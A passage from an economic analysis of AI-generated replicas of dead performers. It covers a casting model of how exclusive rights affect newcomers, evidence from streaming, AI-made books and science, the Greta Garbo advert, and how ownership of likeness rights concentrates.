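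The cost of building a replica matters less to newcomers if rivals cannot copy it. A producer who built a private replica would earn 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, more than it would earn with a newcomer. A rival who spent another 4 on a second version would lose money. One film would use the replica and nine newcomers would work, just as under an exclusive right. If building cost more than 5, nobody would build a replica under either rule.

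How far the estate limits licences also depends on how quickly the replica's draw falls as more films use it. So far, a second film has added nothing to the total draw. Suppose instead that building is free and that each film's draw falls by only 1 for every extra film, so that one film draws 10, two draw 9 each and three draw 8 each. The estate earns most by licensing three films for a fee of 3 each, whereas six films would use the replica if it were free to use. If the draw did not fall at all, the estate would license all ten films, and newcomers would have no work under either rule.

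| Assumptions about the replica | Newcomers hired under an exclusive right | Newcomers hired under free use |
|---|---|---|
| Free to build, fixed total draw | 9 | 8 |
| Costs 4 to build, rivals can copy it | 9 | 10 |
| Costs 4 to build, rivals must build their own | 9 | 9 |
| Free to build, draw thins out slowly | 7 | 4 |
| Free to build, draw never thins out | 0 | 0 |

Exclusivity therefore helps newcomers when replicas are cheap to build and lose appeal with use. It harms them when replicas are expensive to build but easy to copy, because an exclusive right may then be the only reason anyone builds one.

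### What AI has changed

AI has clearly made replicas easier to build. When producers announced in 2019 that James Dean, who died in 1955, would star in a new film, they planned to lay computer-generated images made from old footage and photographs over a stand-in actor. In 2024 the Copyright Office said that people needed only minimal expertise to make realistic replicas quickly, and Crabtree-Ireland told the Senate that a few seconds of audio or a single photograph was enough. Equity's supporters wrote to the British government in November 2026 that lifelike replicas "can be generated by anyone", according to Inquisitr. Unlike the two unions, the Copyright Office had no interest in stressing the danger.

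Lower costs weaken Rothman's argument and strengthen the union's. If a usable voice replica costs almost nothing to make, the lack of a right will not stop people from making it, and producers would use more replicas if they were free than if an owner charged for each one. Background voices, short advertisements and dubbing probably come closest to this case. The Kilmer film suggests that a leading role still takes more effort, and its makers had family material that a rival would lack.

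A rival also no longer needs the builder's files to make a replica, because AI can learn a voice or face from recordings that are already public, although the owners of those recordings may object. Suppose a star has a total draw of 16 and each producer must build a separate replica. Under free use, one film uses the star if building costs 4, two if it costs 2 and three if it costs nothing. An exclusive owner would license one film in every case. So as building gets cheaper, the number of newcomers hired falls from nine to seven under free use but stays at nine under an exclusive right.

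It is much less clear whether AI makes a star's appeal fade faster or slower with use. Audiences may tire sooner of a face that appears everywhere. But AI also allows uses that hardly compete with each other, such as the Darth Vader character in *Fortnite*, who could hold a different conversation with every player. An estate that earned as much from the thousandth use as from the first would have no reason to limit supply, so its exclusive right would not protect newcomers. Heald found that the owners of old songs did little to ration them, which suggests that estates may not limit replicas either.

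### What the model leaves out

The model treats a newcomer's job as a single payment, but a first leading part is also how producers and audiences discover that a performer is good. The producer who takes the risk gets only some of the benefit, because a newcomer who becomes a star can work for others. Producers therefore have too little reason to cast unknown performers even without replicas, and each lost part may harm the industry more than the model implies. Evidence on what happens when established names leave a field is a better guide to the size of this loss than invented numbers.

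The few newcomers who succeed will eventually have valuable replicas of their own, so the right that protects a dead rival today may later benefit their heirs. But that chance is worth very little to a beginner, as the earlier calculation of a few dollars for a perpetual term suggests.

A bigger problem is that the model includes only one dead star, while the real number grows every year. If ten dead stars had separate owners and their films did not compete for audiences, each owner would license one film and no newcomer would be hired. Under free use, five stars would be enough to fill all ten films. Exclusive rights would therefore delay newcomers' loss of work but not prevent it, unless the stars' appeal faded as their audiences died.

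Many people may prefer living performers. If this preference reduced the replica's draw from 10 to 9, the second film under free use would no longer be profitable, and nine newcomers would work under either rule. If it reduced the draw below 5, nobody would use the replica. The examples in Bartholomew are mixed. Critics attacked advertisements featuring Kurt Cobain and Bruce Lee as tasteless, but a digital Whitney Houston has had a residency in Las Vegas. This preference can affect casting only if audiences know whether they are watching a replica, which strengthens Rothman's case for clear disclosure when a performer has not approved a replica's performance.

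Some replica films would not be made without the dead star, and these need not take a job from a newcomer. If an eleventh producer would make no film without the replica, that producer could pay the estate up to 8, whereas one who could hire a newcomer instead would pay no more than 5. An estate that wanted the most money would choose the eleventh producer, and all ten newcomers would keep their jobs. In practice, the estate may not know which films depend on its star, and the producers who most need a star may be the least able to pay. Other films need a dead person only briefly. Sheffner reminded the Senate that *Forrest Gump* used 1994 digital technology to show its fictional hero talking with Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, and the film still had a large living cast.

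A film with a replica in the lead may still hire a living performer to provide the movement, as the James Dean project planned to do. The model treats a newcomer in that job as out of work, which understates their pay. The assumption is more accurate for their career, because the audience sees only the dead star's face.

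## What happens to newcomers when established names stay or leave

The casting model relies on assumptions about how strongly a dead star's name attracts audiences and how quickly they tire of it. Nobody has yet measured either over a career, but older research shows what happens when a dominant figure disappears from a field, and recent research shows what happens when AI fills a market with new work.

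### Why a few names attract most of the audience

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that cheap copying can let a slightly better performer earn vastly more than a good one. Suppose a town has 1,000 music fans and two singers, each with a 500-seat hall. A fan would pay up to $10 to hear the better singer and $9 to hear the other. Both halls fill, and the singers earn $5,000 and $4,500. Then both start selling recordings that cost $1 to copy. If the better singer charges just under $2, every fan buys her recording, because the other singer would have to charge less than the $1 cost of a copy to compete. Her profit is only about $1,000, but it would be nearly $1 million if she could reach a million fans, and the other singer would still earn nothing. Real fans like variety, so the other singer would earn something.

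Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars could emerge even among equally talented performers. People enjoy a singer more when they already know the songs and can discuss them with friends, so they benefit from following the singers other people follow. A performer who gains an early lead by luck can then keep extending it.

The effect of replicas on newcomers depends partly on why stars succeed. If stars are simply better, audiences gain something when a replica replaces a weaker living performer. If Adler is right that performers can become stars because they are already well known, a newcomer may be just as good and still lose the part because nobody has heard of them. Fame and talent usually come together, so the two explanations are hard to separate in practice.

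Recording removed the limit on copies a century ago, but new performances still took the star's time. Even the busiest film actor can make only a few films a year, and none after death. A replica removes both limits. On Adler's account, the longer career may matter more than the extra work each year, because each new release would make the name familiar to people too young to remember the original career. But teenagers mostly talk about music with other teenagers, and may prefer to share a singer of their own.

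### Scientific fields after a leading scientist dies

The best measurements of what happens when a dominant figure leaves come from medicine and biology. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. For each paper that a star's laboratory had published in the five years before the star's death, they used a PubMed algorithm to find other papers on the same narrow topic, which gave 3,076 subfields. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, and used difference-in-differences to compare how many papers appeared before and after each death.

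Scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6% more in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while the star's former co-authors published 20.7% less. Because co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, total output still rose by about 5%, although that estimate is imprecise. The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase.

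The stars do not seem to have kept rivals out deliberately. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Outsiders more likely saw little point in challenging a famous name. Outsiders' papers increased by 13% after the death of a star in the more-cited half of the group, and by about 4%, which could be chance, after the other stars' deaths. Some stars' influence also outlasted them, as outsiders' papers showed no clear increase where many of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons between subgroups as correlations, because the fields differed in other ways too.

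If the results held for performers, replicas of dead stars would discourage newcomers just by being there, and so audiences would miss some of the best new work. Science is an imperfect comparison, though, and the economists advise against extending their findings even to other sciences.

Most of the increase came from scientists who had published little or nothing on the topic but already had careers elsewhere. First-time authors wrote only about 1% of the papers in the data. The scientists who moved in did not publish more overall, so part of their new work replaced papers they would have written on other topics. In film, the equivalent would be a successful television actor who takes over a dead star's kind of role, and a beginner might then get the television part.

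The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young. Fields that lost an older star changed little, perhaps because rivals had already moved in. Many of the people whose replicas have commercial value had stopped working long before they died, so their deaths opened few jobs. A replica of someone who retired decades ago brings a competitor back into the market, while a replica of an actor who dies at the height of a career keeps one there.

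Finally, a dead scientist's papers stay in print, just as a dead actor's films stay available, but the laboratory stops producing new ones. The study measured what happened after the new work stopped. A replica would resemble a laboratory that kept publishing under the dead scientist's name, and the data include no such case.

### Record sales after a musician's death

Musicians can become stronger competitors for a while after they die. Leif Brandes found that an artist's record sales rise by more than 50% after their death, according to Warwick Business School's *How David Bowie vinyl charts success backs up research*. After Bowie died in 2016, 19 of his albums entered the British album chart and 13 of his singles entered the top 100. Nostalgia explained some of the buying, but Brandes thought the publicity worked mainly as advertising that introduced the music to new customers.

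There is much less research on this than on copyright terms. Renard and Gretz (2019) found only one earlier published study of how a star's death affects music sales, though others had looked at prices for painters' work and for celebrity memorabilia on eBay. The sales figures also cover only the dead artist's own records. A fan who buys *Heroes* in January may buy one fewer new album that month, which could take a sale from a living singer, or may spend money that would not otherwise have gone on music.

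An estate with a replica could create this kind of publicity whenever it liked. Something similar already happens without replicas. In March 2026 Netflix released a documentary about the early years of the Red Hot Chili Peppers, and American streams of the band's songs rose by 11%, or 3.4 million, that week, according to the *Midyear Report* (2026) from Luminate, which supplies the data behind the Billboard charts. Americans played 733 billion streams in the first half of the year, so one revival hardly matters to a newcomer, but hundreds of estates releasing new songs every year would matter more.

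### How much listening goes to older music

Old and new names compete directly on streaming services, because a subscriber pays nothing extra to play either. In *Scared Hitless?*, Tim Ingham calculated from Luminate's annual data that catalogue music, meaning anything more than 18 months old, accounted for more than 75% of American audio streams in 2025 for the first time. Streams of newer music fell from 339.3 billion in 2024 to 334.0 billion in 2025.

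Older music's share depends on how it is defined. Statista's *Music Industry* gives an earlier American figure of 72.6%, which counts sales as well as streams and leaves out older albums that are still in the top 100. In Quebec, songs from the past 18 months account for 28% of streams, according to Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Growth of music streaming slows*. The shift toward older music is clearer than its exact share, since Statista also shows current music falling from 37% of American consumption in 2019 to 27%.

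Songs count as catalogue once they are more than 18 months old, so catalogue includes a lot of recent music. Nearly half of American streams in 2025 went to music released since 2020, but only about a quarter went to current music. Catalogue songs from this decade therefore made up about a quarter of all streams, or a third of catalogue listening. By this measure, a singer who became famous in 2023 is now mostly a catalogue artist.

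Ingham's breakdown by release date is more informative, though it covers only the 500,000 most popular tracks each year.

| When the music came out | Share of US audio streams, 2024 | Share of US audio streams, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s and earlier | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 1980s and 1990s | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 2000–2009 | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Latest five years (2020–24, then 2021–25) | 49.6% | 43% |

The group that includes everything Elvis Presley released in his lifetime had less than 3% of listening, and its share was falling. Music from the 1980s and 1990s gained the most. This pattern suggests that each generation's favourites gain listeners and then lose them, which gives newcomers some hope that even the biggest names eventually stop dominating. It also supports the earlier guess that an estate's income declines over time, at least where the estate can sell only old recordings.

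Surveys exaggerate how much people listen to old music. In Luminate's latest figures, 60% of Gen Z listeners say they listen most to music from the 1990s or earlier, up from 18% in 2021. Yet music from before 2000 made up only about 12% of American streams in 2025. That share covers every age group, but the youngest adults are unlikely to differ so much from everyone else. Competition from old recordings also varies by genre. A new rock band faces far more of it than a new Latin singer, since tracks more than five years old account for 75% of rock listening, up five points from a year earlier.

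Comparisons with the era of records and CDs are particularly hard to interpret. Charts then recorded album sales, but not how often people played the albums at home. Streaming services count every play, so they include listening to old music that sales figures missed. The stock of old songs also grows every year, while current music covers only the last 18 months. Some of the rise in catalogue listening would therefore have happened even if tastes had stayed the same. The rise still affects what new artists earn, because most services divide their revenue by share of plays.

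The biggest hits take a smaller share of streams than they did in 2019, even as catalogue has grown. The ten biggest American hits of 2025 had 0.42% of audio streams, about half the top ten's share in 2019. According to Loudest's *Global Music Streams Surge Nearly 10% To 5.1 Trillion In 2025*, more than 120 million of the 253 million tracks available worldwide had ten plays or fewer that year, while 29 tracks passed a billion. For most beginners, being unheard is a bigger problem than losing out to any particular star.

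Replicas will make the catalogue figures harder to use. A new song in a dead singer's voice would count as current music for its first 18 months, so many such releases could make new music appear to recover while living newcomers lost listeners.

### What AI-made books did to entry and earnings

AI has already added a great deal of competition to creative markets, and the most detailed evidence is about books. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses a sample of more than 330,000 titles to represent the 10 million e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Software that detects AI text flagged almost no books released before 2023, about 30% of those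 from 2023 and more than half of those from 2025.

AI made it easier to become an author but not to find readers. More than 40% of books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published earlier. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than others in the same category and month. Most of that gap arose because less successful and less experienced writers were more likely to use AI, but AI-assisted books also attracted fewer readers than other books by the same author. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the technology improved. The increase in releases added many moderately popular books, but it did not improve the 200 most popular new titles in each category and month.

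Reimers and Waldfogel estimated what AI books were worth to readers by comparing all new books with the selection readers would have had without the AI books. They estimated that in 2025 the AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7%, with a range of 3% to 10% depending on how readily readers switch between books. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain modest. Authors who were publishing before the new AI tools arrived have since released more books, and their output without AI has held steady.

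That result is only partly reassuring for established authors, because releasing books is not the same as earning money from them. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined earnings using daily sales records for 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance and crime. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a fifth of the titles and earned 11% of the revenue. These books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

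Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of titles selling each quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. That contrast is weaker than it looks because their sample includes only books released since January 2023. Every title on sale in the first quarter was therefore new, while later quarters include older titles that still sell a few copies. Revenue per title would probably have fallen even without AI.

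A better comparison uses the same period for every book, from pre-orders to 90 days after release. Books with no detected AI text earned less per title in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genre groups. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI arrived latest and spread least, and earnings rose by 35%. These books also held about 63% of the top sales positions in genres and months with more AI releases, compared with 88% in those with fewer. This is what one would expect if AI books were taking sales from the others. But this was not a randomized experiment, and a change in readers' tastes could have produced part of the pattern.

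The two studies are compatible, because established authors can publish more books while each book earns less. The main results leave out the group most relevant here, people who began writing after 2022 without using AI. These writers had neither an existing readership nor the speed that AI provides, so if each title earns less, they probably suffered most. Some newcomers clearly did well by using AI, though a new byline doesn't always belong to a new writer. The highest-earning AI byline brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon took its share.

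All of these figures depend on detection software. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a detector that wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts in a large test, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, cautions that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Detectors may classify heavily edited AI drafts as human, so the books without detected AI may include some AI competition.

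### Images and music

Displacement seems clearer for images. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast their findings with a study of a large stock-image marketplace, where AI brought in new sellers and more variety but sharply reduced the number of images made without it. Another study found that human artists who drew in anime and manga styles produced less after AI image generators appeared. Buyers of stock pictures rarely care who made them, but many readers follow particular authors, which may explain why established writers kept publishing. If so, a known name protects its owner against cheap AI work, and newcomers lack that protection.

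AI may also reduce the effort that lets a beginner stand out. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI help sped up the early stages of professional illustrators' pictures but reduced the return on continued work. A significant number of the illustrators accepted a worse final result to save time. Applying this to beginners is a guess, since the experiment involved only professionals, but a market full of quick, adequate pictures would leave less room for careful work by an unknown illustrator.

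AI recordings are still a small part of music listening. Luminate counted about 412 million plays worldwide for the five most-played tracks made with or by AI in the first 24 weeks of 2026. That is roughly 0.015% of the 2.8 trillion plays in the first half of the year, though thousands of smaller AI tracks would raise the share. The most played, "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", is a new version of a 2013 hit by the Belgian singer Stromae, so its familiarity may have helped. The most popular in the United States, "Livin' on Borrowed Time" by Breaking Rust, ranked 4,304th there.

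### AI content in general and replicas of named people

Most of the AI books came out under unfamiliar pen names. They competed on low prices and volume, and any beginner could use the same tools. A replica competes on a familiar name, which only the estate's licensees may use under an exclusive right. General AI content therefore makes it easier for new people to enter the market but harder for them to earn money, while replicas strengthen people who succeeded long ago.

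A flood of anonymous work could also increase demand for replicas of dead stars, if it makes people rely more on familiar names. Someone facing thousands of unfamiliar books has more reason to choose a name they trust, which is Adler's mechanism again. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that some prolific AI pen names may have built up a following this way, but say they have no data to test it.

Producers also have an option that the casting model left out. A company that finds an estate's fee too high can invent a synthetic actor or singer who resembles nobody, and a law on replicas would not stop it. An exclusive right protects newcomers only if producers who turn down the dead star hire a living person. Many may not hire one for background voices or stock advertising, where AI is already good enough and nobody needs a famous face. An estate's control is therefore likely to protect living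 performers less as invented performers improve.

### Whether audiences value replicas as much as living performers

In 2023, C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar reported experiments in which people rated art lower when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they could not otherwise tell it from human art. Comparison with AI art could also make human art seem more creative. These results suggest that newcomers who can show that they are real people would benefit, provided that the AI work beside theirs carries a label.

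Book buyers usually get no such label. Amazon asks authors to disclose AI-generated text but does not tell readers, and none of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed it. The lower ratings of AI books therefore reflect the books themselves more than objections to AI on principle. Publishers still expect buyers to care whether AI wrote a book. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it.

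These results apply only partly to replicas, because a painting or novel by an unknown author has no existing fans. Somebody who loved a dead singer may forgive a synthetic performance that they would dislike from an invented singer, or may find it more offensive because they loved the real one. There are a few cases of licensed replicas, and reactions to them have so far been split.

### Greta Garbo and the bearings company

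On 30 September 2026 SKF, a Swedish maker of industrial bearings, released a 99-second advert starring Greta Garbo, who made her last film in 1941 and died in 1990. SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by the Guardian and Reuters, describes how SKF made it. The company described Garbo's features to image generators in words instead of giving them pictures or footage, which are under copyright. A human actor performed the part, and the generated face was laid over the actor's own. SKF got permission to use a recording from an early film for the voice.

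Garbo's family approved. Her great-nephew Craig Reisfield, one of three relatives who manage her legacy, told the Guardian that he found the result touching. He said "I won't say no" to further work and mentioned a film role as a possibility. The paper's film critic, Peter Bradshaw, gave the advert one star and called its Garbo a "Stepford robo-star". It is hard to judge from either reaction whether the advert succeeded commercially, because it was meant to interest industrial customers in magnetic bearings. It did get an engineering company into the international press, which an unknown actor would probably not have done.

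The advert probably took little work from newcomers. Its script relied on Garbo having appeared in a 1921 film that promoted SKF, so the company had no obvious reason to cast an unknown. The advert also gave a living actor a job, though not a visible one. A feature film would be different, since a living woman could play almost any leading role given to a synthetic Garbo.

Garbo had been absent for so long that no actor working today ever competed with her for a part. Recreating her also took much less material than the collection of family footage used for the Val Kilmer film, which supports the union's side of the casting argument. But making one advert in which the replica speaks for a minute and a half is much easier than making a film.

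### Data that would isolate replicas

None of these studies separates replicas of named people from other AI work. Luminate distinguishes tracks AI helped make from tracks AI generated, but a generated track in a dead singer's voice would fall into the same group as one by an invented singer. Streaming services could fix this by recording whether a voice belongs to an identifiable person, whether that person is alive, and who gave permission. Casting databases could record the same for faces.

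With such records, economists could adapt the method of Azoulay and colleagues. They would match each dead star whose estate starts to license replicas with a similar star whose estate does not, then count how many performers with few previous credits got the same kinds of role before and after the licensing began. The comparison would be difficult because estates will license when demand is already rising. Using the state where each star lived at death, which decided Marilyn Monroe's case, would help because it has little to do with how fashionable the star is today.

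Dubbing offers a cleaner test. When the regular French or German voice of an American star dies, the distributor can either recast the part or build a replica, as happened after Alain Dorval's death. The names of dubbing actors are public, so a researcher could follow actors who replaced a dead colleague and see whether the job led to more work. There would be few cases, and distributors may use replicas mostly for the best-known voices.

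Experiments could give an answer sooner. Researchers could show people trailers for the same short film starring a newcomer, a dead star's labelled replica, the same replica unlabelled or an invented face, and let them spend real money on tickets. They should then ask each buyer what they would have watched if that film had not existed. Suppose 100 people choose the replica film, and 20 of them would otherwise have watched a newcomer, 50 another established star and 30 nothing. The replica would then have taken 20% of its viewers from newcomers, a share economists call the diversion ratio. If this ratio is close to zero, dead stars mostly compete with living stars, and a long right does little harm to newcomers' audiences even if estates license freely. If it is high, the number of replicas a law allows matters a great deal to newcomers.

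## Who ends up owning the replicas

The number of replicas that reach an audience depends on who decides whether to license them. The performer decides first, then the heirs, then often a company that has bought the rights or manages them for a fee. A technology company may also control the software that generates the performance.

### From the performer to the platform

The company that held Marilyn Monroe's rights sold her name, likeness and image to a joint venture controlled by Authentic Brands Group, an American brand-licensing firm, according to *RALS-MM LLC Sale of Marilyn Monroe Assets to ABG*, a notice from the seller's lawyers, Loeb & Loeb. The Independent's *Marilyn makes a comeback from beyond the grave* reported that Authentic's founder, Jamie Salter, was already talking about licensing a computer-generated Monroe for new films. Despite the 2012 ruling against her rights holder,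 her persona has continued to earn about $10 million a year by Forbes's count, according to a profile of the celebrity agent Mark Roesler on Magzter, a magazine site.

Heirs who want to sell or license a replica right first have to work out its value, and estimates can vary widely. Michael Jackson's estate valued his image and likeness at about $2,000 on its tax return, while the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) valued them at about $434 million. In 2021 a court valued them at about $4 million, because accusations of child abuse had ruined his reputation by the time he died. The lawyer Sharon Klein describes the case in ACTEC Foundation's *How Artificial Intelligence (AI) Is Redefining Publicity Rights* (2025) and notes that the IRS's figure did not account for replicas. Families who sold before AI made replicas cheap to make may have given up that value without knowing it.

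Some people sell rights to their likeness while they are alive. The golfer Jack Nicklaus sold rights in his name and likeness for $145 million in 2007. The buyer later said it could make AI replicas of him, but a New York court ruled in 2025 that he had not clearly given up exclusive control.

The company that runs the software is the last holder in the chain. In *Illusions of Control*, Binker Cosen (2026) argues that control over a replica passes in small steps from the person to the platform, which sets safeguards and prices and decides whether the replica can move elsewhere. She writes about consumer products, and an estate with lawyers can bargain for more control. But if the estate cannot export a voice model from a company's servers, it has to rebuild the voice to change suppliers.

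### Companies that hold many personas

Authentic Brands Group buys rights outright. Thomas Ryan, who reported on the prospectus for its planned share listing in 2021, lists Elvis Presley, Muhammad Ali and Marilyn Monroe among its properties, along with living athletes such as Shaquille O'Neal. About 18% of its 2020 revenue of $489 million, or $88 million, came from the entertainment division that holds these names, which also included *Sports Illustrated*. The rest came from clothing and other consumer brands, so even the best-known buyer of dead celebrities' rights was mainly a fashion business.

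According to Quartz's *What do Shaq, Forever 21, and Elvis have in common?*, Authentic Brands Group made none of the products itself. Its licensees paid for manufacturing and stock, while it kept ownership and a veto over marketing. More recently, it set up a production studio in Beverly Hills to make films and television from its brands. An owner with its own studio can cast its dead stars without paying a licence fee, which makes them cheaper for it than for an outside producer.

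Roesler's firm, CMG Worldwide, is an agent and needs approval from the family or estate before it can license a replica. In its 2026 brochure, the firm claims more than 3,000 personalities and brands, 35,000 contracts and $1 billion in deals over 45 years. That averages about $29,000 a contract and $330,000 a client over the whole period. The figures come from sales material, and another page of the brochure gives 1,700 personalities. Still, they suggest that a typical client earns little, while Jackson and Presley each bring in more than $100 million a year, according to Forbes.

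CMG also has its own technology studio, Worldwide XR. In one of its projects, an escape room, John Wayne's synthetic voice guides players through a hunt for buried gold, a job a living voice actor could have done.

ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, runs a marketplace where companies can ask to use famous ones. Its announcement, *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace*, lists Caine and more than 25 others, including Maya Angelou and the mathematician Alan Turing, and names CMG among the agencies that will bring in more estates. ElevenLabs handles the licensing agreements and admits only verified performers and rights owners, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*, so every voice on offer is well known. The marketplace makes it easier to hire a dead star but not to audition an unknown actor. Small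 obstacles affect which song a producer picks for a film, so they probably affect the choice of voice too.

### Why ownership may concentrate

A producer who wants ten historical figures for a museum or a game would rather sign one contract than trace ten families. Owners with many names can also find licensees in advance. Ryan reports that Authentic Brands Group typically signed a main licensee before completing a purchase, which an heir with the rights to one relative cannot easily do. Salter told Forbes in *This Entrepreneur Has Turned Dead Celebrities—And Dead Brands—Into A $400M Business* that few estates were "exploiting these assets correctly". He has an interest in saying so, but he may well be right about families with no experience of licensing.

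Policing imitations also costs less per person in a large portfolio. *Elvis’ Ghost or Digital Replica?* (Cuntz, Lutes and Sahli, 2025) reports that online takedown notices mentioning deepfakes grew about 16% a month between October 2022 and January 2024, or roughly ninefold overall. Suppose the software and lawyers needed to deal with such imitations cost $300,000 a year, whether they protect one person or 300. A minor estate could not pay that alone, but 300 estates could pay $1,000 each. CMG has hired the detection company Loti AI to monitor imitations of its clients, including Judy Garland and Rosa Parks (Ganz, *Estates of Jimmy Stewart, Judy Garland, Rosa Parks to be protected*).

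CMG's brochure also presents enforcement as a source of new business. CMG's software ranks infringements by sales and web traffic so that the firm can turn the biggest infringers into paying licensees. A newcomer's unlicensed video might therefore go unnoticed until it became popular.

Large owners can also afford to test the law in court, which few families could do. On 6 November 2026 the companies that control Elvis Presley's music, name and image sued the music generator Suno in a federal court in California. They rely on Tennessee's ELVIS Act as well as copyright, and submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples, according to Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and screens uploaded audio. The court has yet to rule on the claims. The Express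 Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) reports that one of the plaintiffs, Authentic Brands Group, has also sued Anthropic over the alleged use of 274 songs to train its Claude models.

Heirs may also prefer to sell the right for cash. Suppose a replica earns a steady $1 million a year after a star's death. A family with one star bears the whole risk that the star goes out of fashion, so it might discount future income at 12% a year. A company with 100 stars can absorb a few failures, so it might use 7%. The table shows what the right is worth to each, in millions of dollars. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between the two values, so a wider gap makes a sale more likely.

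| Length of right after death | Worth to the family | Worth to the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 70 years | 8.3 | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| No end | 8.3 | 14.3 | 6.0 |

A family has about four times as much incentive to sell the rights under a 70-year term as under a ten-year term. Removing the limit adds very little to that incentive.

Cuntz and colleagues also give the most direct evidence so far on post-mortem rights. Five states, including New York and Hawaii, introduced such rights between 2009 and 2021, but only for people who died after the change, which let the economists compare dead celebrities with and without protection. Losing the right reduced a celebrity's popularity and was associated with more competition over the name, and owners without it relied more on copyright and trademarks. The fall in popularity supports the estates' claim that an owner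 keeps a name in front of the public, though the study did not measure what happened to living performers. The greater reliance on copyright and trademarks favours a company that owns a dead singer's songs and trademarks as well as the name over a family that inherited only the rights to the singer's face.

### Evidence from music catalogues

Nobody has measured how concentrated replica ownership is, so the nearest comparison is the trade in song catalogues. In May 2026 Sony Music Publishing (2026) announced that, in partnership with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, it would buy the whole portfolio of Recognition Music Group from funds run by the investment firm Blackstone. By July Sony owned more than 45,000 songs from about 150 catalogues, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Loeb Advises Sony Music Group on Acquisition of Recognition Music Group Catalog* (2026). Shaw (2026), in *Sony to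 Pay Almost $4 Billion for Bieber, Neil Young Catalog*, put the price at $3.5 billion to $4 billion, or about $25 million a catalogue.

The purchase shows that investors will pay to bring many artists under one owner. It is weaker evidence on whether this consolidation is speeding up, because Recognition had already assembled the 150 catalogues and Sony bought them as a block. According to Luminate (2025), Goldman Sachs counted 10 catalogue deals in 2020, 21 in 2022, 11 in 2024 and five in the part of 2025 it covered. A count of deals does not measure any owner's market share, and individual deals can be very large. Queen's 2024 sale to Sony reportedly exceeded $1 billion.

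Investors also increasingly own catalogues that other companies run. Music Zone's *Catalog Acquirers* describes big music companies keeping control of licensing while private equity and sovereign funds own a growing share of the rights. Warner's venture with the private equity firm Bain, for example, paid more than $300 million for the Red Hot Chili Peppers' recordings. A newcomer who wants to license something cares most about who handles the request, so a list of owners could understate concentration if many investors hired the same manager. Mergers do not always change much either, and Chan (2026), in *BMG+Concord Deal Would Underscore the Power of Music Publishing*, expects that combining those two publishers would not immediately shift the balance of power.

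Owning an old recording does not obviously give the owner the right to replicate the singer. In a 2026 lawsuit against Suno, the songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery argue that a record company's authority over a recording does not let an AI firm use the performer's identity, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. If they win, catalogue buyers will need to buy replica rights separately. Cuntz and colleagues note that certain multimillion-dollar catalogue sales already included publicity rights. Universal Music and Authentic Brands Group went further by forming a joint initiative to buy and manage artists' brands, according to Authentic Brands Group's *ABG and Universal Music Group Announce Strategic Initiative*.

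Film may follow music. The Ankler's *Val Kilmer and Immortal IP Stars* treats the boom in music catalogues as the model for private equity firms that might buy actors' likenesses, and describes Tom Cruise as a potential annuity worth billions. This forecast covers only the handful of actors who can sell a film on their name alone.

### What keeps ownership dispersed

Inheritance divides rights among heirs. Prince left no estate plan, and his $300 million estate passed to a sister and five half-siblings. Klein suggests that families could also divide a right of publicity among several structures to reduce tax, as they do with a family business, because a minority share that is hard to sell has a lower taxable value. In music, Caoui and Galasso document that the average number of songwriters and publishers per song tripled between 1958 and 2021. That increase came from more people collaborating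 on each song, whereas the rights to a person's likeness start with one owner and are divided only through inheritance and sales. Divided rights are harder to license, so a buyer who reunites them can make a profit.

An agent's position is also less secure than an owner's. CMG Worldwide began representing Presley, Monroe and James Dean in 1982, and Authentic Brands Group now owns the rights to two of the three.

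Demand is the main limit on concentration. A company has little reason to buy a name that nobody asks for, and a producer who finds one dead singer too expensive can try another dead singer, a living one or an invented voice. Even famous names can fail to find backers. *Finding Jack*, the 2019 project that was to star a digital James Dean, had the estate's approval but collapsed. The Ankler attributes this mainly to reluctant financiers and distributors, but also to a backlash from actors and discomfort among audiences. In its view, both the tools and the audience are now ready, although the Kilmer film was still looking for a distributor when the article appeared.

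### How the length of the right changes the stock

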